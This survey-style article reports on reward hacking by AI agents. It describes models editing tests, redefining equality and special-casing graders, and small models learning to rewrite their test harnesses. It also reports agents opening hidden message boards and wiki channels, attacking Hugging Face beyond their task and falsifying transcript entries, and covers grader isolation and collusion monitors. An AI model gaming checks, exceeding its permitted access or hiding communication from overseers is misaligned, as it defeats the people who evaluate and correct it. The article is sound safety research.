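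The instructions told the models to stop and report faulty tests and not to modify them. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which one expected answer had changed, and 54% of those with directly contradictory tests. On shorter, single-file problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but the methods they used are still relevant:

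- editing the tests
- redefining what counts as equal, so that any comparison succeeds
- counting how often the tests call a function, and answering differently each time
- recognising a particular test and returning the answer it expects

On the contradictory tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

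Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on those edits. The other three cheating methods still worked. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also removed information that honest programmers use, and scores on the original, solvable tasks fell.

These rates apply to tasks on which an honest model can't score. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the attempt by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

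### When honest reward is scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a similar effect during training. They trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody told them to.

In about the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with statements that could not fail, and this behavior soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

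The models went back to rewriting because it earns more reward. If a model honestly solves 10% of the problems (an invented figure), it earns 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while a successful rewrite always earns 3.5. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting. The other model solved fewer and did return. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. Both models went back to rewriting sooner when the limit was tighter, which is good evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions causes the change.

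They also developed a penalty based on the model's internal activity, but they concede that restricting write access to the tests is generally simpler.

### Training against an incomplete test harness

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang trained models against a test harness (the program that runs and scores the tests) with three deliberate weaknesses. The submitted code could change how the harness compared values, stop it early, or supply a settings file that it would load. The researchers used a complete harness, kept out of training, to measure whether the programs really worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the weak harness and less than 10% on the complete one.

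They trained Qwen coding models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and models from two other families. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for the 1.5-billion model, 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. Their discussion of size gives no rate for the 32-billion model, so it is unclear whether the increase continues. The smallest model's low rate is weak evidence that a larger model trained on the same harness would rarely hack.

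In the 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete harness rose to 49% by about step 100, then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the weak harness climbed to 86%. Frequent hacking began around step 164. Beigi and colleagues also gave the model fixed solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. The model answered these questions well by about steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively, well before it began hacking frequently.

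Those answers helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did well on the questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did badly. The model can get the idea that a test might have gaps from the questions themselves, so its answers show what it can work out when prompted, not what it was already considering.

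In its reasoning at step 40, the model defended 82% of a fixed set of hacked solutions as correct. By step 200, it defended only 14% of them and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. The model may have misunderstood the task early on, but that can't explain most of the later hacking.

Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they repaired two weaknesses and left one open, the copies switched to exploiting the open one. After 60 more steps, they exploited it 49% to 61% of the time, depending on which weakness was left open.

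Training another copy of the model with rewards from the complete harness reduced its hack rate to 3%. But restoring the weak harness after 80 steps brought frequent hacking back within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The original run included the time needed to discover the exploits, which the copy already knew. A low hack rate after a grader repair therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten the exploit, and hacking may return quickly if a later version of the grader reopens the gap.

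### Known in general, missing from the design

Schmidhuber considered reward function tampering in 2007, and Everitt and colleagues described it in detail before any of these language-model experiments. The routes were therefore all known in general terms, but a designer who knows that agents can tamper with graders may still not notice that the agent can write to one particular file.

| Case | What the agent could change | Verdict |
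|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's curriculum | its own reward code | known route |
| Wu and Tang's training runs | the function that ran the tests | known route |
| Beigi and colleagues' weak harness | how the harness compared values, when it stopped, and its settings | known route |
| METR's timed tasks | the clock that the scoring code read | probably a missing link |
| Avalon-M1's reward file | the file that held the reward | missing link |
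| Avalon-M1's proof checker | the contents of mathematical definitions | misjudged route |

Researchers opened the first three routes on purpose. In the reward-file case, the designers created the file and gave the agent a shell with administrator rights, but apparently did not realize that the shell gave the agent access to the file. METR's designers knew that the score depended on measured time, but seem to have overlooked that the submitted program could change the clock.

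The proof checker is different because it had a safeguard. Its designers recorded a fingerprint of each definition's type, meaning the kind of object it describes, to stop an agent from swapping in an easier problem. The agent could still rewrite the rest of the definition, which the fingerprint did not cover. As with the lookup-table compiler, the designers had foreseen the route but overestimated their defence.

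Edits to ordinary test files are harder to classify. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports an incidence of 2.4% to 19.4% before the system's developers added defences. The developers must have known that a coding agent can edit files in its own project and that the grader ran tests from there. They may have thought such edits would be rare, or may not have considered them, so the verdict is "misjudged route or missing link".

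Such gaps probably persist partly because programmers designed ordinary testing tools to check their own work. A programmer who wants to find bugs has no reason to redefine equality or replace the clock, so the tools load the submitted code into the same running program as the tests. The submitted code can therefore change the grader while it runs, even if the test files are write-protected. A diagram that shows the grader only as a set of test files leaves out this route, so write-protecting them appears to cut every arrow from the agent to the grader.

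### Grading outside the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to keep the agent's version of the tests from determining the score. *LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits to test files. Zhang and colleagues isolate protected test files and restore them before scoring.

Zarov and colleagues go further, because their agents can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the compiler and system libraries. Before and after grading, a server outside the sandbox compares a current list of the important files with one made at the start. An agent can fake a file's last-edited date, but the system separately records when the file last changed, and the agent lacks permission to falsify that record.

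They rejected several simpler designs. Using tools in the sandbox to check that those same tools are intact would be circular. Building and running submissions on the outside server would make tampering with the sandbox pointless, but it would put the agent's code next to the reference answers, on a machine that every session shares. They also chose not to withhold grades whenever an inner sandbox failed, because an agent could then break that sandbox deliberately and get an error instead of a grade.

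The one gap left in Zarov and colleagues' design is that some checks still run tools inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of those tools in a coordinated way could hide its changes. They haven't seen this happen, and the replacements would appear in the command log, which they keep outside the sandbox.

Protecting the files doesn't protect a grader that loads the submitted code. A designer can instead run the submission as a separate program and pass only its output to the grader, which does the comparing and timing. A program that recognises particular tests would still pass, which is a reason to keep some tests hidden even when the agent has a public set.

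A grader can be wrong even when the agent can't change it. *LEGO-RL* reports that in 2.5% of cases the grader applied the reference fix, so the reward did not reflect the agent's work. This is a grader error rather than reward hacking, because the agent's behaviour did not cause the reward. A check for tampering would not have found it.

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working as agents improve, since a capable enough agent may get around most defences. OpenAI says that in July 2026, agents changed evaluation settings on its own research computers.

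Isolation is also impossible if the grader is the user. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction and learns to shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Decoupled approval would remove the incentive if the shift raised the user's ratings of every action equally. But an assistant that gets its user to like one habit raises the ratings of that habit alone, and the proof does not cover this kind of influence.

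## Hidden channels between agents and shared infrastructure

Agents may be able to influence one another even when none of them can access the grader. Agents that run separately may share a file store, a network connection or a training objective, and causal diagrams that each cover only one agent omit any influence between them. An early case involved two neural networks that had no tools and only redrew pictures.

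### A photograph inside a map

CycleGAN is a method for turning images of one kind into another, such as aerial photographs into maps. A network $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a network $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Training rewards images that look real and penalises any difference between an original and the result of a round trip:

$$\lVert GFx - x\rVert + \lVert FGy - y\rVert.$$

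The penalty was meant to make the map keep the photograph's meaningful content, such as roads and buildings. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes networks trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The rebuilt photographs contained details that nobody could see in the maps. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced perfectly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. $F$, the network that made the maps, had learned to store the details in brightness variations too faint to see, and $G$, the network that rebuilt the photographs, had learned to recover them.

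Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. This is close to a blocking test, because the networks stayed the same and only the fine detail changed. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 did almost as much damage as stronger noise. Another experiment is more convincing, because a fragile network might fail both of these tests without any hidden message. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ drew both trees.

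The low penalty was a warning sign, because many photographs fit the same map and a round trip without hidden information must lose some detail. Suppose two equally common photographs differ only in the brightness of a roof, 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other (invented figures), and both give the same map. Whatever brightness $G$ outputs, its average error is at least 0.2. An average error well below 0.2 means that the map encodes the roof's brightness somewhere.

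The verdict is "misjudged route or missing link". The designers wanted information to pass through the map, so the networks used the intended path if the diagram has one node for the map. If the diagram separates the map's visible content from its faint variations, the link from those variations to the rebuilt photograph was missing. Chu and colleagues suggest adding an image channel to hold the leftover details, so the networks don't need to hide them.

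### An adversary that favoured its partner

PAIRED is a training method in which one agent, the adversary, sets tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary and the antagonist are both rewarded for the gap between the two players' scores,

$$R_{\text{antagonist}} - R_{\text{protagonist}},$$

and the protagonist is rewarded for closing it. An impossible task earns the adversary nothing, because both players fail, so it should learn to set tasks that are hard but can be done.

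Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED's designers tried it on a simulated robot, letting the adversary change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. The adversary appeared to make movement harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between them without teaching the protagonist anything.

The method assumes that both players face the same test, but the adversary told them apart. The designers never fully established how. The players may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was playing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. The method's assumption probably leaves out a causal link from the player's identity to the adversary's choices.

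A blocking test would replay to the protagonist the same resistances that the adversary applied to the antagonist. If the gap collapsed, favouritism had produced it. Fixing the sequence of resistances before either player starts would close the route completely, but it would also prevent the adversary from responding to what the robot does.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep apart, unlike the networks in CycleGAN and the agents in PAIRED, which shared an objective by design. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and left off many of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

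*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. The agents installed software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The service was not built to keep its users' activity separate, so agents noticed traces of one another and began leaving messages.

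About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers and copied private source code. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused and left.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the order of events better, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't trust this method to earn a pass, since they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether an agent had obtained its flag through the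 intended flaw. They called such a scorer "causal" and were trying to hide how they had obtained their flags.

OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve the score.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate. They found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. That claim is consistent with the investigators' finding only if the falsified transcripts and those logs are different records.

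### Whether an attack that earned nothing is a reward hack

If an agent had simply submitted a flag it produced without exploiting the intended flaw, that would have been a plain reward hack. The attack on Hugging Face was a failed attempt at a reward hack, because it did not raise the score. A route that did end in reward appears in the models' training.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into where the library was stored, copied the original and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together. The increases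 fit this explanation but don't show which rewards taught the habit.

Impossible tasks contributed too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

Time may explain some of this difference. Agents given more room to reason were more likely to use the board, and an agent that can't solve its task has more reason to keep going. Wu and Tang's models also turned to rewriting their tests when honest reward was scarce.

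### The separations that failed

OpenAI relied on several separations, and the same service undermined most of them.

| Assumed separation | What connected the two sides | Earlier trace |
|---|---|---|
| one agent from another | a package service that all of them used | a note to other agents on May 12 |
| sandbox from internet | the same service, which could fetch packages from outside | internet access on May 26 |
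| agents from research infrastructure | flaws that gave agents control of the service | administrator access on June 26 |
| one run from later runs | material left in shared storage | agents finding earlier notes on May 13 |

In May, the route from one agent to another was a missing link. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the package service, so it knew that they all used it, but it had apparently not considered that one agent's activity there could reach another. The route to the internet was misjudged. OpenAI had foreseen the danger and trusted the service to control the agents' connection to the outside world, but that barrier did not hold, as with the sandbox in Avalon-M1's Redis task.

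OpenAI could have taken the traces in the table as warnings, and its staff did see some of them. The first note, from an agent whose training task depended on a file it couldn't open, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the service offline.

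OpenAI then rebuilt the service, closed the openings it had found, and resumed the security tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had set up a new board using a different method. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), interprets the same record as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

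The verdict therefore depends on whose knowledge counts as the designer's. The board was a known route that the responders of June 27 left open, but the link may still have been missing for the people who restarted the tests. If the company as a whole is the designer, the July board was a misjudged route, because OpenAI had evidence of the first board and expected its repairs to be enough.

### An old wiki as a message board

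Other OpenAI agents had been using a public website in the same way. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, discovered this. The agents had a web-research task that, in the researchers' words, allowed them to "read the internet but not to write on it" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). They still found a way to write on an obscure German wiki, where they asked for answers and pooled what they knew.

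According to TechSpot, the researchers' dataset contains 14,666 edits made under 3,103 agent names between May 11 and July 2. The first edit came one day before the first note on OpenAI's package service. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers believe the two groups of agents were separate, and it also reports later finds on 12 more websites. The two groups turned to very different channels in the same week, which suggests that the cause was how the models were trained and that the package service just happened to be available.

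The designers knew that the agents could send requests to websites, but apparently not that some sites would let such a request change a page. The agents could therefore change pages without any failure inside OpenAI's network. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks.

### When the testers supply the link

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a similar case at Meta, where a model that had internet access by mistake exploited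 a vulnerability at another company.

OpenAI's agents had to create their own connection to the internet, whereas Anthropic's testers gave the models one but told them it did not exist. A model that believed this and attacked a real server was not reward hacking, because it was doing the kind of thing the test was meant to measure, but to the wrong target. It would be reward hacking if the grader gave the model credit for an answer that it was supposed to find itself but got from the outside system.

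Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. This recklessness matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't show that a model was exploiting its reward. The testers' mistake resembles a misjudged route, because they had considered the network but relied on a separation that was not in place.

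The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives models open internet access during testing and turns off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* reports that agents in separate runs, most of them using Mythos 5, left messages for later runs in a public code repository. The testers probably hadn't anticipated that internet access would let one run pass information to the next.

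### How a cheat spreads through a shared record

The message boards let agents share methods of cheating, but these incidents can't show how much the sharing changed any agent's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the faulty tests only by cheating. Members of a team could read a record of one another's submissions, each labelled as accepted or not. Vaid built this channel into the experiments, so it was a known route.

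Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

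Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teams built these records as they worked, so the gap may partly reflect that cheating was easier on some problems. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. These effects are large, but smaller than the first comparison suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

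A teammate's cheat can influence an agent by supplying a method that works and by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by keeping the code the same and changing the record's description of it.

| What the agents saw | Agents who cheated, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| the cheat, its label and the sentence about acceptance | 81 |
| the cheat and the sentence, no labels | 74 |
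| the cheat and its label, no sentence | 68 |
| the cheat alone (a separate experiment) | 54 |

Removing the labels reduced the count by 7, removing the sentence reduced it by 13, and removing both reduced it by 27. Each signal can partly replace the other, so a test that blocks only one would understate how much the appearance of permission matters. Most agents still used the method when both signals were removed.

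This helps explain why cheats spread even when they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Rejection denied permission for a cheat but left the method visible in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat there cheated themselves.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

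In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, none of it labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents in these networks cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

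Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 16,129 of the agents used one model, so the percentages are poor predictions for other systems. The experiments are much better evidence that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

### Finding the links between runs

With 1,200 agents, there are 1,438,800 possible channels from one agent to another, counting each direction separately. Nobody can check them one by one, but a single shared service can create all of them. A designer should therefore list the shared services instead of the channels, including caches, logs and public websites, and check whether anything an agent does on each service leaves a trace that another agent can notice. An audit of a single environment can miss these channels because each environment may look sound on its own.

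A designer can run a simple test of isolation between runs by having one run write a random marker everywhere it can, then searching for the marker in everything a second run can read. To test the boundary between the sandbox and the outside, the designer can check whether the sandbox can reach an external test server. These tests find openings that already exist. To find openings that agents could create, the designer has to run capable agents under close supervision and explicitly instruct them to contact each other. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Designers need to repeat the tests after every repair, since the second message board appeared within days of the service's return.

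If runs were monitored one at a time, the May 12 note would look like an agent asking for a missing file. To recognise a channel, a monitor must also cover the runs in which other agents find such notes and answer them. Counting incidents isn't enough either, because in the training run that OpenAI reviewed, serious cases increased while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant.

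*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes measuring how a message changes the receiving agent's action. This is close to a blocking test between agents, because the monitor can replace the message and see whether the receiver still does the same thing. The measurement can distinguish a hidden code that a partner acts on from one that every agent ignores.

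When agents need a shared record, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, since other agents would then see neither how to cheat nor any sign that cheating is allowed, but Vaid did not test this.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It made this estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Alerts also have to lead to action, and on June 27 the run continued after responders had found the message board. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

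## How published taxonomies sort the same cases

Published taxonomies of reward hacking mostly sort cases by features such as what the agent did or which part of the system it exploited. These are easier to establish than who at a company knew about a message board, and when, which takes a long investigation.

Everitt and colleagues sort cases by whether the agent tampered with the reward process, through the reward function or its input, or only gamed the reward function. They also describe input tampering as one variety of gaming, so the two categories overlap.

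Dharna and colleagues sort cases by whether the reward or the environment was at fault. A flawed reward gives a high score to behaviour that follows the rules but defeats the purpose, while a weak environment has a glitch or omission that lets the agent skip the challenge. They call this boundary "necessarily fuzzy" and sometimes classify a case by how the problem was fixed. That doesn't settle the case of OpenAI's hiders, which ran away forever across an endless floor, because the team changed both the reward and the arena. Dharna and colleagues concede that the case would fit either category, and file it under the environment. They put their cases about large pretrained models in a separate section, so the phantom crafting in Minecraft gets neither label.

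Wang and colleagues ask at which level the exploit took place:

- **feature:** surface traits that tend to go with high scores, such as length, politeness or flattery
- **representation:** shortcuts to an acceptable answer, such as invented reasoning or benchmark gaming
- **evaluator:** the blind spots of a judge or reward model
- **environment:** tests, logs, tools and observation channels, including rewritten tests and misleading camera angles

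The taxonomy presents its levels as an escalation that follows the agent's capability. The older cases don't support this very well. The grasping robot had far less general ability than a language model that pads its answers, yet the robot's camera trick belongs at the highest level. A case's level seems to depend at least as much on what the agent can reach as on how capable it is.

### Lists of observed behaviour

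Other researchers start from logs of what agents did. Thaman uses six categories:

- **leakage:** taking the answer from information that lies next to the task
- **tampering:** changing code or settings that affect the measurement
- **sequence manipulation:** skipping required steps or forging their results
- **proxy gaming:** exploiting a parser or a weak measure, such as a self-reported running time
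- **special-casing:** fitting the visible checks without solving the general problem
- **denial of evaluation:** crashing or stalling the grader to avoid a bad score

Denial of evaluation never earns credit in this benchmark, but Thaman logs it as an exploit attempt because it targets the evaluation. One run can belong to several categories, and a fixed order of precedence determines the primary one. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented its accuracy scores in one run, Thaman recorded the run as sequence manipulation. The run also fits the definition of proxy gaming, since its report satisfied a checker that tested only the report's form.

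Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, sort 3,632 hacks of command-line tasks into eleven categories.

| Category | Hacks | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | passed the tests with no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | fabricated the expected output |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | met the letter of the task but not its intent |
| Structural extraction | 529 | read the grader's code or answer key |
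| Binary hijacking | 428 | replaced or patched system tools |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | used a trivial method that happened to pass |
| Mutable-input tampering | 322 | changed shared state through a side channel |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | inserted dead code to satisfy a text check |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | manipulated timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | weakened security while reporting compliance |
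| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | presented the exploit as legitimate |

The counts add up to 6,447, or nearly 1.8 labels per hack.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) merged eleven public datasets under six headings: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. This meant translating the datasets' existing labels, including one set with 54 subcategories. When a session in METR's MALT dataset had several labels, they kept the one that came first in a fixed order. Sabotage was first in that order, and they filed it under deception.

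Their headings separate some very similar acts. They classify modifying a test as evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests as environment exploitation, and overwriting a grading function as reward tampering. But in their example of reward tampering, the agent has access to a file called `test.py` and replaces a checking function, which could equally count as modifying a test.

The overlap is worse in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), which gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking and then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. It also lists reward tampering and wireheading separately, although Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for a form of reward tampering.

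### Five cases side by side

The table applies each scheme to five cases. The altered grader case comes from Wu and Tang's experiment, where small models rewrote the function that ran their tests.

| Scheme | CoastRunners | Evolved radio | Grasping robot | Fix from version history | Altered grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | gaming | gaming | input tampering | gaming | reward function tampering |
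| Dharna and colleagues | flawed reward | weak environment | flawed reward | weak environment | weak environment |
| Wang and colleagues | feature | evaluator or environment | environment | representation | environment |
| Thaman | proxy gaming | proxy gaming | proxy gaming | leakage | tampering |
| Bercovich and colleagues | constraint loophole | hollow implementation | output spoofing | structural extraction | mutable-input tampering |
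| Quan and colleagues | evaluation gaming | evaluation gaming | no clear fit | evaluation gaming | evaluation gaming or reward tampering |
| The four verdicts | misjudged route | missing variable | misjudged route or missing link | missing link (for the first designers) | known route |

Dharna and colleagues classified the boat, radio and robot cases themselves, and Wang and colleagues list camera-angle hacks and rewritten tests. Most of the other labels come from applying the published definitions. Some of these labels fit loosely because the behaviour lists describe language-model agents that work with files and commands.

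The schemes are most consistent on the altered grader, since most of them have a category for interfering with the measurement. None of them classifies what the boat in CoastRunners did as tampering.

The taxonomies differ most on the grasping robot. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the robot tampered with the input only if it changed the relation between grasp and picture by more than the designers meant to allow. A working arm will always hide part of the object, so the answer depends on how much hiding the designers meant to allow. Dharna and colleagues treat the rater's judgement as the reward and call it flawed, while Wang and colleagues classify the hack by the camera. These labels are compatible because everyone accepts the same chain from movement to picture to judgement, and each scheme names a different part of it.

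### Anticipated and unanticipated routes under one label

Thaman's "leakage" category can cover cases with any of the four verdicts. o3 copied the grader's index file, which was a known route because Thaman had left it readable. The later commits were probably a missing link for whoever first built repair tasks from public repositories. A forgotten package cache can be a missing variable, and the encoded BrowseComp answers were a misjudged route.

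Developers can also judge the same loophole differently. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers removed later commits and leftover files that could expose the solution, and graded each patch in a separate environment so that changes to the agent's own machine couldn't carry over. They clearly anticipated both routes. If an agent still found a fix in a file they had overlooked, it would get the same label in a list of behaviours as an agent that read a commit history no one had cleaned up.

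"Tampering" is just as mixed. It covers Wu and Tang's known route, the misjudged route in Avalon-M1's proof checker, and the missing link behind Avalon-M1's reward file. Dharna and colleagues' "flawed reward" includes both the boat, whose designers misjudged a route, and the flower-watching Pokémon agent, whose designer missed a link.

The verdicts also group different behaviours together. A boat circling a lagoon and a compiler made from a lookup table both count as misjudged routes, but no single rule could find both in a log.

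Behaviour labels also don't establish the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) makes a similar point about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An existing taxonomy divides such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. *EvalSafetyGap* calls these types "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because assigning one requires evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom. Likewise, when a log shows that an agent read the Git history, a blocking test is still needed to show that the agent's fix came from there.

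### Detection, repair and comparing models

Behaviour lists are the most useful for detection, since a monitor can search a log for a read of the grader's files but not for a designer's beliefs. They also show which hacks are hard to spot. Bercovich and colleagues had an AI judge rate how suspicious each session looked, before and after they rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove any mention of hacking. They measured the judge by AUC, the probability that it rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest session. AUC fell by 0.02 overall, but by 0.04 for algorithmic simplification and 0.03 for constraint loopholes, the two categories that look most like ordinary work.

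Quan and colleagues tested six language models as detectors. The four stronger models with complete results correctly classified at least 98% of the reward-tampering items but only 54% to 72% of the environment-exploitation items, of which there were at most 43. There were 334 reward-tampering items, the same number that one source, Countdown-Code, contributed, so the high accuracy may have more to do with that dataset being easy than with reward tampering being easy to detect.

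Categories can reveal differences between models that don't appear in a total. In Thaman's benchmark, leakage was the main exploit among models with exploit rates below 1%, while sequence manipulation and tampering were the main exploits for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

An overall score, however, depends on how the benchmark divides cheating into categories. *CheatBench* (2026) averages ten categories equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark has only two categories, leakage and tampering. Model A cheats on 40% of leakage tasks and no tampering tasks, while model B cheats on 10% and 20%. A averages 20% and B 15%, so A looks worse. If tampering were split into two categories with the same rates, A would average 13% and B 17%, so B would look worse. *CheatBench* also warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's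 designers planted.

Dharna and colleagues' division is useful for repairs because it suggests whether to start with the reward or the environment. Everitt and colleagues' scheme is better for choosing a training method, since they propose different remedies for a corrupted reward function and a corrupted input. Wang and colleagues' levels help an auditor decide which part of the grading process to inspect. The four verdicts mainly help with the next design, by showing whether the designer needs a fuller diagram or a better estimate of rewards.

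### How reliable the labels are

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction matters when hacks are rare. Two raters who each flag 10% of runs at random will agree on 82% of them (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82).

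Raters agree fairly well about whether a hack occurred. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed generated coding sessions for realism and for the presence and type of hack, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. They accepted about 81% of the samples but rejected more of them in subjective categories such as runtime manipulation.

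Reviewers agree less when the labels are finer. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), three AI reviewers reached kappas of 0.82 and 0.76 in two settings when they only had to flag or clear a submission. With four labels, which also separated honest from uncertain work and hacks from attempted hacks, the kappas were 0.63 and 0.60.

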